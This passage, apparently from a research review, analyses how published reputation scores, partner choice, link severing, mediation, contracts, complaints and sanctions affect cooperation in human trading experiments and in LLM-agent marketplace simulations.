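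An experiment could separate some of these explanations by measuring how agents respond to a partner's record and how much they protect their own. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests of this in single-round prisoner's dilemmas. The first compares how often an agent cooperates with strangers who have high and low reputation scores. The second compares how often it cooperates when told that future opponents will see its action and when told that nobody will. A model could pass the first test by punishing defectors and fail the second by defecting even when its action is public. Publishing scores among such agents would lead them to punish defectors but would do little to deter defection.

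### A market where buyers can limit their losses

Zhu and colleagues also tested reviews in a market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers choose high or low quality, and buyers choose a customised product, a standard one or nothing. A seller earns the most, 3, by selling a low-quality customised product, but the buyer then gets 0. If the customised product is high quality, the seller gets 2 and the buyer gets 3.

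A buyer that expects low quality can choose the standard product, which gives each side a payoff of 1. This choice lowers the seller's profit and leaves the buyer better off than a bad customised product would. Acting on a bad review is therefore in the buyer's immediate interest and doesn't require cheating anyone.

Reviews raised the average share of high-quality products across all eight models from about 20% to 68%. For DeepSeek with reasoning, that share rose from 11% to 99%, and the share of customised purchases rose from 8% to 95%. For GPT-4o mini, the share of high-quality products rose only from 0% to 13%, and buyers stopped choosing customised products. With Kimi, 99% of products were high quality, but buyers chose the customised version only 38% of the time, so sellers earned less from their good reputations than they could have.

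Buyers could also refuse to buy. According to the description of the market, they selected their sellers, although according to the prompts the market matched them with sellers. In either case, they had safer ways to respond to a bad record than agents who could only defect in return.

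## Letting traders refuse, choose or leave

In most of the markets described so far, traders could respond to a bad record only by defecting. Other markets let a trader decline an offer, trade with a rival instead or end a connection permanently. These options make it easier to act on a record, and some also increase what a defector has to lose.

### Declining a trade

A trader that declines a known defector's offer avoids a loss without damaging its own record. It therefore has no reason to let the defector exploit it, even if the market publishes only first-order records.

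A defector loses as much when partners refuse to trade as when they defect in return, so with δ at 0.8 the threshold in the barter market is still about 42% of partners. That share is easier to reach when partners can refuse, because refusing a defector is in each partner's own interest.

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, studied trades that buyers could decline, using 144 participants at Pennsylvania State University. In each round, the computer paired a buyer with a seller, and each started with 35 cents. A buyer who declined kept the 35 cents. If the buyer paid, the seller chose whether to ship the item. Shipping left both with 50 cents, while not shipping left the seller with 70 cents and the buyer with nothing.

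Each participant spent half of the 30 rounds as a buyer and half as a seller. In one version, buyers met a new seller every time and knew nothing about them. In another, they also met new sellers but saw each one's full shipping history, which the software recorded accurately. In the third, the same two people traded throughout.

The table gives the average results, using shipping rates from a companion paper, *Trust among Internet Traders* (2004). The last column is the product of the other two.

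| Market | Buyers who ordered | Orders that sellers shipped | Possible trades completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New sellers, no record | 37% | 39% | 14% |
| New sellers, full record | 56% | 73% | 41% |
| Fixed partners | 83% | 87% | 72% |

Publishing the record nearly tripled the number of completed trades. Without a record, 16 of the 48 participants ended up with less than they would have had if nobody had traded, but no participants did when the record was published.

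Buyers could decline in all three versions, so the experiment measures what a record adds when buyers can already refuse. It cannot show how much of the benefit would disappear if they couldn't.

Buyers used the record to decide when to refuse. They ordered 65% of the time from sellers who had shipped their last order and 33% of the time from those who had not. Buyers were better off refusing the second group. Declining left a buyer with 35 cents, while ordering left an average of 17 cents if the seller had not shipped last time and 40 cents if the seller had.

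The end of the game gives evidence of deterrence. Everyone knew there would be 30 rounds, and trade stayed fairly stable until it collapsed in the last two. Many sellers had evidently been shipping to win future orders, and stopped when there were hardly any left.

Even so, a third of buyers ordered from sellers who had just cheated someone. A seller gains 15 cents from an honest sale and 35 from a theft, so over many rounds, always stealing earns more unless honest sellers receive at least 2.3 times as many orders. Sellers who had shipped their last order received only about twice as many orders as those who hadn't. But buyers could see the whole history, and they ordered less from sellers with more failures on record. Participants who shipped more often also tended to earn more in total, though this is partly because sellers with more orders had more chances to ship.

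An accurate public record was still much less effective than a lasting relationship. Bolton and colleagues tested the standard prediction that only the information matters, not whether it comes from a buyer's own experience or someone else's, and their results contradict it.

### Choosing among sellers

In that experiment, when a buyer refused a seller, the seller kept 35 cents and soon met another buyer. If buyers can choose their sellers, a seller with a bad record may have no customers.

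Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2012), in *Competition fosters trust*, compared the effects of information and choice in a trust game. When the people receiving trust were anonymous, hardly anyone trusted them and they rarely deserved it. Making them identifiable quadrupled efficiency, but only to about a third of the maximum. Adding everyone's complete history had no further effect. Having them compete to be chosen, with minimal information available about them, almost eliminated the lack of trust and trustworthiness.

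The earlier paper *Pricing and Trust* (Huck, Ruchala and Tyran, 2007) gives detailed figures from a related experiment at the University of Erfurt. Each market had four buyers and four sellers, who traded for 30 rounds. Everyone could see the full history of every seller. In nine markets the computer assigned each buyer to a seller at random, and in nine others the buyers chose their sellers.

A buyer could order a product of uncertain quality or settle for a simple item that every seller stocked. At a fixed price of 55 points, the payoffs were as follows:

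| What happens | Buyer earns | Seller earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer orders, seller provides high quality | 30 | 25 |
| Buyer orders, seller provides low quality | 5 | 50 |
| Buyer takes the simple item | 20 | 15 |
| No buyer comes to the seller | – | 0 |

A seller gains 25 points by cheating a buyer. If the computer assigns the next buyers, each one who refuses the uncertain product still buys the simple item from that seller, so the seller loses only 10 points per refusal, and it takes three refusals to make cheating a net loss. If buyers can choose another seller, the seller loses 25 points for each customer who leaves, and it takes only two.

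Huck and colleagues also ran markets in which sellers set their own prices. The table gives the results of all four versions. A trade counts as successful if the buyer orders and receives high quality.

| Rules | Buyers who ordered | Orders of high quality | Successful trades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned seller, fixed price | 51% | 73% | 37% |
| Chosen seller, fixed price | 90% | 94% | 85% |
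| Assigned seller, seller sets price | 36% | 60% | 22% |
| Chosen seller, seller sets price | 85% | 80% | 68% |

With the price fixed and the same records on display, choice more than doubled the share of successful trades. Average earnings rose for both groups, from 649 to 831 points for buyers and from 709 to 758 for sellers.

The gain came from deterrence as well as from buyers avoiding bad sellers. In the markets with choice and a fixed price, quality was 100% in almost every round of the second half. It then fell sharply at the very end, when sellers had no further use for a good reputation. Sellers who cheated only then must have been able to cheat earlier and chosen not to.

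Letting sellers compete on price made their records matter less to buyers. When sellers could set their prices and buyers could choose their sellers, 85% of purchases went to the cheapest seller and only 58% to the one with the best record. Prices fell so low that honest sales earned little, and a fifth of the products buyers ordered were of low quality. LLM agents that shop mainly on price would create the same problem, however clearly the market displayed reputation scores.

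The small size of these markets probably made choice more effective. *Pricing and Trust* also reports, in its summary of earlier research on competition, that buyers did not need to see every seller's history as long as they could recognise sellers and remember how each had treated them. A buyer with four sellers soon has experience of all four. In a market with thousands, a buyer choosing a new seller would have no memories to rely on, so a published record should matter more there than it did in the laboratory.

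### Ending a connection

How well cutting a link deters defection depends on how soon the partner can cut it and how easily the defector can find another partner.

Suppose a trader in the barter market defects on a partner who keeps delivering until it gets a chance to cut the link. The defector earns 3 per round until then and nothing afterwards. An honest trader earns 2 per round, or 10 in total when δ is 0.8. If the partner can cut the link in only one round out of ten, the defector earns about 10.7 in total, which is still more than the honest trader. At three rounds out of ten, the defector earns only about 6.8. The break-even point is one round in eight.

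*Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) tested the effect of letting people change their links more often. According to The Harvard Crimson (2011), about 800 volunteers took part online. They could keep their points or donate them to the small group of people they were connected to, and they learned what the others had done. A participant who stopped donating because of one selfish neighbour would therefore also hurt the generous ones, while cutting the link punished only the selfish neighbour.

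Rand and colleagues found that cooperation declined when the links between participants were fixed or could change only occasionally, but stayed high when participants could update them often. People tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate. The Harvard Crimson reports that people who had refused to donate were twice as eager to cooperate after a group excluded them. If that is right, exclusion changed the behaviour of some defectors as well as protecting their neighbours.

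In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) suggest another reason why letting people change partners helps. People whose neighbours mostly defect may still benefit from switching to cooperation, because a generous reputation attracts better partners. They offer this as a hypothesis to explain why people in changing networks were not very sensitive to how their neighbours behaved. Selfishness still spread in these networks, which they attribute to cooperators retaliating against it even when this left them worse off. Being able to leave therefore does not stop people from retaliating.

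A defector that loses one partner may find another. If every partner cuts the link as soon as it is cheated, but the defector has a probability r of finding a new victim in each later round, it earns 3 + 12r on average. This exceeds the honest trader's 10 if r is above about 0.58. To prevent defection from earning more than honest trade, the defector must therefore be without a partner in at least about 42% of later rounds, the same threshold as for refusal. Victims can cut their own links without a published score, but potential new partners need one because they have no experience of the defector.

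Gallo and Yan (2015), in *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*, let participants choose their connections and varied what they knew about one another's past actions and about who was connected to whom. Gallo explains in PsyPost's *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks* that knowing others' past actions was the main reason for high contributions. Seeing the network mattered more for who contributed with whom, because it let contributors form their own community. Each interaction in that community was 23% more beneficial than one in the less cooperative community.

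Rand and colleagues varied the opportunity to leave, while Gallo and Yan varied the information. Their results suggest that records help people who can change partners, and that changing partners often helps people who can see what others do. But the experiments used different designs, so we cannot combine their results to estimate how much information and partner choice each contribute. However, in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016) had 156 people play prisoner's dilemmas in groups of six, and telling them about every interaction in the group, instead of only their own, did not promote cooperation.

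A market operator can also help change who trades with whom. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, ran a public goods game with 1,024 people in 64 networks. In some networks, they added simple programs that used only local information to intervene in people's choice of partners. Cooperation rose from a baseline of 60.4% to 79.4% by the end, a better result than the other strategies they tested achieved. An operator could similarly use published scores to suggest better partners to traders who do not look for them.

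### LLM agents that can disconnect

The system that Ren and colleagues built for LLM agents, called RepuNet, combines reputations, gossip and the power to disconnect. After two agents interact, the following happens:

1. Each agent writes an assessment of the other and gives it a score from −1 to 1. It also updates an assessment of its own reputation.
2. Each agent decides whether to keep the other as a possible future partner.
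3. An agent with something to say about the encounter can tell a third agent, who rates how credible the gossip is and updates its own opinion.
4. If the listener already has a connection to the agent in question, it can cut that connection. It cannot form a new one until the two have met.

These are private opinions that spread by word of mouth. There is no public score that every agent sees.

Ren and colleagues tested the system with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini and repeated each scenario five times. The first scenario was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary programme to save energy. In the third, one agent proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment, another decided whether to invest, and the proposer could then break its promise.

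The table gives the average rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment over the last five rounds.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| No gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip, but no reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither gossip nor reputations | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The full RepuNet system worked about as well in the prisoner's dilemma with two other models. It raised cooperation from 0.10 to 0.95 with Qwen3 plus and from 0.25 to 0.95 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

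Reputations clearly made a large difference when agents could also change their connections. But no condition kept reputations while preventing agents from disconnecting, so the result cannot be attributed to either one alone. A market operator who plans to publish scores and assign partners therefore cannot rely on the 0.93 figure. Ng and Shen's market of eighteen agents, covered in the next section, also includes a rule for severing links.

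Removing gossip, the agents' only way of learning about others' experience, lowered cooperation by just two to four percentage points, which also suggests that published records may do little. Most of the benefit came from agents' own dealings with each other, as in the experiments with fixed partners. However, a group of 20 is small enough for agents to meet repeatedly. In a larger market, they would have less direct experience of each other, and information from others might matter more.

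It is also unclear how far the system deterred defectors. The instructions for the prisoner's dilemma described ten of the agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic. If all 20 played equally often, a cooperation rate of 93% means the self-interested agents cooperated at least 86% of the time, so most of them must have changed their behaviour. However, agents with low reputations became isolated. If they therefore played less often, the average would have risen even if they kept defecting whenever they could. The average rate is thus consistent with either deterring defectors or protecting other agents from them.

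The altruistic agents also needed protection. Without reputations or gossip, cooperation fell to 9% even though half of the agents had instructions to cooperate. So an operator who fills a market with altruistic agents should not assume that they will keep cooperating once others exploit them.

In the energy scenario, about 90% of gossip was positive, and the agents mentioned most often tended to have better reputations. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip. The pattern was nearly the opposite in the York experiment, where cooperators who had to pay for public reports were more likely to report a defection than good conduct. Praise can help agents find good partners, but they can't use it to identify a defector unless they treat silence as a bad sign, which would be unfair to newcomers because nobody has had a chance to praise them.

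The figure for positive gossip comes only from this scenario, and agents in a market where others steal from them might gossip differently. The figure also relies on software that classified the tone of each message. One message praised an agent's "perspective on the program", which describes the agent's attitude rather than what it had done.

### What exclusion costs honest traders

Refusing or cutting off a partner can also hurt honest traders, because records contain mistakes, and the harm is greater when exclusion is permanent. If 2% of honest deliveries are recorded as defections, and everyone permanently cuts off a trader after a single recorded defection, about half of all honest traders will be out of the market after 35 trades.

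Temporary exclusion can deter defection. In the barter market with δ at 0.8, suppose everybody refuses to trade with a defector for one round and then treats it as clean. A trader that cheats at every opportunity earns about 8.3, less than the 10 it could earn honestly. An honest trader punished by mistake loses an expected 1.6, compared with 8 if the exclusion is permanent. But a one-round exclusion deters defection only if at least 62.5% of partners refuse to trade, compared with 42% if the bad record never expires.

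Traders may also exclude others for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In the University of Cambridge's account of his experiment, *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks* (2015), Gallo says the defectors arguably brought their exclusion on themselves, but warns that the same pattern would be undesirable if it arose from something neutral, such as an accent. LLM agents that are free to cut links could avoid partners whose messages have an unfamiliar style. An operator would notice this only by comparing the conduct of excluded agents with that of the others.

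Honest sellers can lose business when another seller steals. In the market with full records, Bolton and colleagues found that buyers ordered from a seller who had shipped its last order about 67% of the time if their own last order had arrived, but only 58% of the time if another seller had cheated them. Theft therefore reduces other sellers' sales, which the thief has no reason to take into account. This helps explain why the record worked less well than fixed partnerships, where a seller who cheats damages only its own future sales. Bolton and colleagues suggest that a market also publish its overall shipping rate, so that buyers do not judge everyone by one bad experience. But publishing a poor overall rate could make buyers more cautious.

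A buyer who tries a newcomer bears the risk, while later buyers benefit from the resulting record. Buyers with access to records ordered from sellers without a history 77% of the time, but those orders left them with 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents they would have kept by declining. When partners are fixed, the buyer keeps the benefit of learning about a new seller. Buyers in that setting trusted new sellers 93% of the time and ended up with 40 cents on average.

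If every buyer in a market with records had thought only of its own earnings, newcomers would have received no orders and could never have built a record. A market of LLM agents that maximise their own payoffs could shut out newcomers in the same way. The operator might then have to pay for newcomers' first trades or insure buyers against losses on them.

Excluding traders also makes a market thinner, and strict exclusion can weaken the competition that keeps the remaining traders honest. If everyone cuts off a tenth of the traders in a large market, about 19% of possible pairings disappear, because a pairing is lost when either side is excluded. The effect is worse where few traders make a particular good. If four of its five makers are cut off, the last one has no competition. Its customers can still decline to buy, but they cannot switch to another seller, much like the buyers in Erfurt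 who were assigned sellers. Those buyers received high quality 73% of the time, compared with 94% for buyers who could choose.

Ali and Miller argued in 2016 that the prospect of exclusion can lead victims to hide a defection to keep trading. This can happen even if the victim does not want to deal with the offender again, because losing a partner makes the victim less trustworthy to others.

Suppose each of a trader's three links is worth 4 in future business, and a trader that defects loses all its links. The trader has 12 to lose, so its partners can safely offer it a trade in which it could steal 10. Then one partner cheats the trader. If the trader reports this and everyone permanently cuts off the cheater, the trader has two links left, worth 8. Its other partners know that stealing 10 would now be profitable, so they offer it smaller trades. If the trader keeps quiet, they keep offering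 the larger trades, and it can steal 10 from one of them. Partners who foresee this would have to keep their trades small from the beginning, because they cannot tell whether a trader has secretly lost a link.

Letting the offender return after a while can solve the problem. If the victim expects the restored link to be worth 3, it has 11 to lose. Stealing 10 is then unprofitable for the victim, so it can report the offender's defection without losing its other partners' trust.

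In an experiment on sharing information about others, Hoffmann found that people whose conduct others could report anticipated changes in the cost of reporting and adjusted how cooperatively they behaved. A market avoids this problem if its software records every delivery. If it relies on reports instead, it has to make sure that victims are not worse off for making them, which is harder when every reported defector is permanently excluded.

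## Comparing a published score with other rules in one LLM marketplace

In every RepuNet experiment that gave agents reputations, agents could also disconnect from each other. Ng and Shen came closer to separating the two by testing a published score in their barter market, both alone and combined with links that agents could cut. They also tested five other rules and a baseline with no added rule. Agents earned less with the score alone than in the baseline, and more when they could also cut links. But Ng and Shen ran each version only once, and the market's design allows several explanations for both results.

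### The market and its eight versions

Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each made one of three goods. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. Agents got nothing from consuming their own good, so they could gain only by trading. Their instructions were to maximise their own utility, meaning the value of what they consumed minus their costs, and to disregard fairness and the health of the market.

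Agents could trade only with their neighbours in a network, and they could accept an offer, reject it or defect. In every version they could also exchange messages, and they saw a summary of all their past dealings with each partner and details of the last five rounds.

Each version lasted 200 rounds. Only the 18 LLM agents traded in the first 50. Ng and Shen then added hardcoded defectors, which always cheated: four at round 51, four at round 101 and eight at round 151. From round 151 on, 16 of the 34 traders were hardcoded defectors.

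| Version | What it added |
| --- | --- |
| Communication only (baseline) | Nothing |
| Published score | A running-average score for every trader |
| Link severing with scores | The same score, and the power to cut links and request new ones |
| Mediation | A neutral party that carries out a trade if both sides delegate it |
| Contracts | Signed agreements for individual trades, with a penalty for breach |
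| Governance | Automatic warnings, then fines of 2, 4 and 6, then suspension for three rounds |
| Complaints | A victim pays 1 to complain. A guilty trader pays 5 and the victim receives 3, but an invalid complaint costs the filer another 2 |
| Costly sanctions | Any agent can spend 1 to take 3 from another |

Under governance, software penalised traders that defected in more than 40% of their trades over five rounds, or at least three times against the same partner. It also penalised traders that produced too little or completed fewer than two trades in five rounds, so an honest agent that nobody wanted to trade with could be fined too.

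The next table shows the 18 LLM agents' average utility per round, summed over each block of 50 rounds. Ng and Shen call these agents honest to distinguish them from the hardcoded defectors, although they were free to cheat one another. Because of rounding, the blocks in some rows add up to 1 more or less than the total shown.

| Version | Rounds 1–50, no defectors | 51–100, 4 defectors | 101–150, 8 defectors | 151–200, 16 defectors | Total |
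| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mediation | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1556 |
| Link severing with scores | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1352 |
| Governance | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1130 |
| Published score | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1105 |
| Complaints | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

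### The score alone

With the published score, honest agents ended 104 points, or about 9%, below the baseline. A third of that gap, 35 points, had appeared by round 50, before any hardcoded defector entered.

Those first 50 rounds are the best place to look for deterrence, because every trader could still respond to incentives. If the score had stopped LLM agents from cheating each other, their average utility should have risen above the baseline, but it was lower. However, utility measures cheating only indirectly. Agents may have hardly ever cheated in the baseline, which would have left the score little to deter, and utility can also fall because agents turn down good trades.

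With these payoffs, an agent gives up a lot by refusing trades. If a partner defects with probability d, an agent that delivers its side of a one-for-one swap can expect to gain 2(1 − d) − d, or 2 − 3d, which is positive as long as the partner defects less than two-thirds of the time. Trading with a partner that defects three times in ten still has an expected gain of 1.1, while refusing gains nothing. An agent that rejects every partner with a slightly imperfect score therefore earns less in the short run, and its refusals deter cheating only if other traders notice them and change their behavior. The totals don't show whether agents were overcautious in this way, but such caution would explain how accurate information could leave them worse off.

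From round 51 the comparison mainly measures protection against defectors, since a hardcoded defector cheats whatever its score. The score version trailed the baseline by 4, 39 and 27 points in the three later blocks, which suggests that it gave no useful protection. But if the early gap of 35 points came from something unrelated to defectors and would have continued in every block, the score version should have fallen another 105 points behind. It fell only 70 behind, so on this reading the score helped a little once defectors arrived. We can't tell from this experiment which reading is right.

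The score also had little room to improve earnings. Even with defectors making up almost half the market, honest agents in the baseline earned 283 in the last block, only 11% less than the 318 they earned in the first. If they had kept earning 318 per block, their total would have been 63 points higher. That is a rough estimate of the most a perfect warning about the defectors could have added, though agents might also have improved with experience.

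The baseline held up because agents could already remember who had cheated them and reject that trader's next offer. If an honest agent loses one unit to each of the 16 defectors and never deals with them again, its direct losses total 16 units over the whole run. A score can prevent only losses to defectors who have already cheated someone else, and new defectors in this market started with a perfect score of 1.0. Ng and Shen also mention a public ledger that honest agents could check, at least in later tests. If the ledger was available in the baseline too, the score only summarised what agents could already find out.

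Spoilage further reduced the temptation to cheat. Agents lost 20% of their stock at the start of each round, and a single unit kept until the next round spoiled completely. In the simplest version of the swap, a defector gains 1 by not making the unit it promised. An agent that has already made the unit has spent that 1 and gets no value from keeping its own good. Unless it can trade the unit to someone else in the same round, it earns 2 whether it delivers or defects. A score might matter more in a market for money or durable goods, where a defector can keep what it withholds.

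The result is weak evidence that publishing scores does harm. It is also a poor guide to markets where traders must deal with whoever the system assigns, because these agents could refuse any trade. It does show that publishing a score may not produce a visible benefit when agents already have private records and can refuse trades.

### Adding the power to cut links

Honest agents who could see scores and change their links ended on 1352, 247 more than with the score alone and 143 more than the baseline. One would expect this pattern if the score is useless unless agents can respond to it.

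However, the version with severing was already 56 points ahead of the version with only the score after 50 rounds. If it had gained another 56 points in each later block of 50 rounds, its lead would have reached 224 by the end, close to the full difference. Most of the advantage may therefore come from something other than avoiding hardcoded defectors.

The prospect of losing a link may have deterred LLM agents from cheating. But the rule also let them request new links, which could raise earnings even if nobody cheated. Each agent needed two goods that it couldn't make, so an agent whose neighbours mostly made the same good as it did would benefit from finding other suppliers.

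The later blocks give better evidence that severing protects agents from defectors. With severing, earnings barely changed, from 339 points in the first block to 336 in the last, while baseline earnings fell by 35. As defectors arrived, the lead over the baseline grew from 21 points to 32, 37 and then 53. We would expect this pattern if agents can drop a cheat and look for a better partner.

Ng and Shen did not test severing without scores, although agents could have decided which links to cut using only their own records of each neighbour. If such a market had also finished near 1350, the score would have contributed little. If it had finished near the baseline, agents would have needed the score to choose which links to cut or request. The 247 points measure the gain from adding link changes to a market with scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much scores add when agents can already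 change links.

### Why mediation did best

As in *CoopEval*, the agents proposed mediators and voted on which to use. Ng and Shen gave them an example design in which the mediator carries out a trade when both sides delegate it and cancels it when only one does.

Under that design, an agent whose partner has delegated a one-for-one swap gets 2 if it delegates too and 0 if it refuses, because refusing cancels the trade, so it gains nothing by keeping the option to cheat. Agents don't need to know anyone's past or care about future rounds, and a hardcoded defector that refuses to delegate gets nothing from them. The honest agent may still lose the cost of a unit it made for the cancelled trade.

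Mediation was also easy to use, with no fee and only one action required per trade. Agents used it for 57.8% of their trades, and Ng and Shen report that none of the remaining trades ended in defection. They suggest that having mediation available discouraged cheating even in direct trades. Another explanation is that agents delegated risky trades and dealt directly with partners they already trusted. Their instructions included similar advice, recommending delegation when a partner had a history of defection and describing it as their "strongest tool against defection". Unless agents under the other rules received comparable advice, some of mediation's lead may have come from this advice.

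The lead over the baseline was 41 points in the first block, then 78, 104 and 124 in the next three. A rule that protects honest traders from a rising number of cheats should produce this kind of growth.

Honest agents' earnings under mediation also rose, from 359 to 407. Ng and Shen interpret this as the market actively recovering under attack, but it seems unlikely that adding traders that always try to cheat made the others richer. Agents may have become better at trading as they learned about their partners. Some defectors may also have delegated trades, in which case the mediator would have made them deliver like any other supplier. A 200-round run without defectors would be needed to show how much earnings would have grown anyway.

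Governance, which came third, also seems to have protected honest agents. It closely matched the baseline for 100 rounds, then led by 38 and 36 points in the last two blocks, when there were more defectors to suspend. Suspension stops hardcoded defectors from trading, while fines don't change their behavior. Governance also spread earnings most evenly. Its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same, was 0.068, compared with 0.221 under mediation. An operator who cares most about the worst-off traders might accept the 17% lower total.

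### Why contracts fell short

In theory, contracts are at least as likely as mediation to sustain cooperation. *CoopEval* proves that both can do so in a subgame perfect equilibrium, and contracts came first in its experiments. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) goes further, showing that if agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every such equilibrium maximizes the group's total reward. But in Ng and Shen's market, contracts finished 79 points below the baseline.

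Part of the reason is that Ng and Shen's agents had to agree more often. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, agents voted once on a contract for a single game, then usually all accepted the winning contract. Ng and Shen's agents had to propose, review and sign a separate contract for each trade. They created 4,817 contracts, rejected 723, let 725 expire unanswered, and signed but then breached 708. About 54% of proposed contracts ended in a completed exchange.

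*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) notes that contracts over joint actions are burdensome to specify and that agents bear any cost of writing a contract again each time they enter one. Two honest agents get nothing in return for that cost, because both would have delivered anyway.

The timing of the losses supports this explanation. Contracts were 47 points behind the baseline in the first block, when there were no hardcoded defectors, then 23 and 13 points behind in the next two blocks, and 4 points ahead in the last. The paperwork seems to have hurt honest agents most when they least needed protection. Ng and Shen also attribute the losses to breaches eroding trust, but that fits the timing less well, since breaches should have become more common as defectors joined.

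They also point to low trade volume. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts, 8,330 with mediation and 12,563 in the baseline. But honest agents earned much less in the baseline than with mediation, despite the higher number of trades, and with contracts they earned 93% as much as in the baseline from about a fifth of the trades. Their combined utility per trade was about 1.7 in the baseline, 3.4 with mediation and 7.5 with contracts. A one-for-one swap creates 4 in total, so the typical contract probably covered several units. Fewer, larger deals reduced their utility much less than the trade count suggests.

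The word "contract" also covers different kinds of enforcement. Ng and Shen's version let an agent break its promise and then penalised it, but a hardcoded defector ignores the penalty. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts that work more like mediation. Two LLM agents crossed a board by paying coloured chips and often needed chips that only the other had. Before the game, they could agree on which squares each would pay for. In one version, the software automatically transferred the promised chip when the other player reached the square, and a player that had run out of chips scored 0. Contracts the agents negotiated themselves could improve cooperation more than ordinary trading did.

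These agents negotiated once for a whole game, and a player that still had the chips could not break the agreement. A market operator could copy both features, for example with a standing contract that covers all trades between two agents and holds the goods until both sides have delivered. The poor result in Ng and Shen's market is evidence against trade-by-trade contracts with penalties, but much weaker evidence against binding agreements in general.

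### Why complaints and sanctions did worst

Given its payoffs, the complaint rule should have worked. A victim that complains pays a fee of 1 and receives 3 if it wins. If it loses the case, it is down 3 in total, so complaining is worthwhile on average when the chance of winning is above 60%. The adjudicator could check claims against the ledger. A trader gains 1 by cheating and pays a penalty of 5 if the victim complains successfully, so it loses on average if more than one victim in five does so.

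Ng and Shen report that the fee and the risk of a fine discouraged agents from complaining, so defectors rarely faced a penalty. That explains why the rule did not help, but not why honest agents finished 357 points below the baseline. If nobody complains, the market should perform like one without the rule. In the first block, agents earned 112 points less than in the baseline, or 2.2 per agent per round. Each complaint takes 3 points out of the group's total, whether it succeeds or fails. For complaints to explain that whole loss, every agent would have had to file about three every four rounds, which is inconsistent with agents being discouraged from complaining.

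The same objection applies to Ng and Shen's explanation of the result for costly sanctions, that agents left the punishing to others (second-order free riding). A market in which nobody punishes should again resemble the baseline, but this one finished 524 points below it. The gap was between 123 and 137 points in every block, including the one without hardcoded defectors. When an agent spends 1 to take 3 from another LLM agent, the group loses 4. If sanctions caused the entire loss in the first block, each agent must have spent about 0.65 per round on punishing others. That would be far too much punishment, aimed at agents that were at least capable of cooperating. If sanctions didn't cause the entire loss, the threat of them or the additional instructions must have led agents to trade less or on worse terms.

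Ng and Shen took their sanctions and the free-rider explanation from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In that experiment, seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds, and those that joined a group with sanctions could reward other members as well as punish them, an option the marketplace left out. DeepSeek-V3 joined that group 98% of the time and contributed an average of 14.3 out of 20 tokens, but it punished only about once for every 20 rewards. People in a similar experiment punished more often than they rewarded. The DeepSeek agents paid for sanctions from a separate allowance of 20 tokens per round, whereas agents in the marketplace had to use their own earnings.

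DeepSeek-V3 therefore cooperated fairly well under a rule that allowed punishment, though it rarely punished. The marketplace allowed the same model to punish but not to reward, which it preferred. An operator considering sanctions for LLM agents would learn more from a version of the marketplace that also allowed rewards and recorded who punished whom.

### How much one run can show

Language models give varying answers to the same prompt, and an early refusal or accusation can change many later trades. With only one run per version, there is no way to estimate how much results vary between runs. The 200 rounds don't replace repeated runs, because each round depends on earlier ones.

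It is unknown how much totals vary between repeated runs of the same market. If they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, about 8% of the baseline total, two runs would differ by more than 104 points, the score's shortfall, nearly half the time. They would differ by more than 247 points, the gap between the score with and without link changes, about 8% of the time, and by more than 347 points, mediation's lead over the baseline, only about 1% of the time. If the standard deviation were only 40, two runs would differ by more than 104 points about 7% of the time. Picking out the best and worst of eight versions after seeing the results also makes large gaps more likely.

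Other simulations give conflicting hints about how much results vary between runs. In *The Energy Society* (2026), LLM agents need energy to stay active, and many results varied widely across the five runs of each setting. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes ten runs of the same fifty-agent world, in which most measures of the network and its members were stable. Those agents were socialising without a set goal, so the stability may not carry over to a market with defectors. When Ng and Shen later replaced the hardcoded defectors with LLM-driven saboteurs, again running each version once, honest agents' earnings under mediation ranged from 13% below the original result to 14% above it, and the market never collapsed.

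Repeating the runs would not separate the effect of a rule from the effect of its wording, because each rule came with its own instructions. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran each version of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 30 times. They described the same payoff-maximising character to the agents in prose, as a bulleted list or as a table. This change in layout alone moved the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, while the same change moved it by 1 point with another model. A fair comparison of market rules would therefore need several wordings of each rule as well as several runs.

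It would also need more than one model. In the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, average contributions ranged from 5.4 tokens for o1-mini to 18.7 for Llama-3.3-70B. With differences that large under one set of rules, the ranking of eight sets could easily vary between models. Mediation seems the most likely to stay first, because its lead was large, grew with the number of defectors, and has a simple explanation that doesn't depend on agents punishing anyone. The order of the score, contracts and the baseline could change with a second run.

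## Adding penalties, deposits or liability to the score

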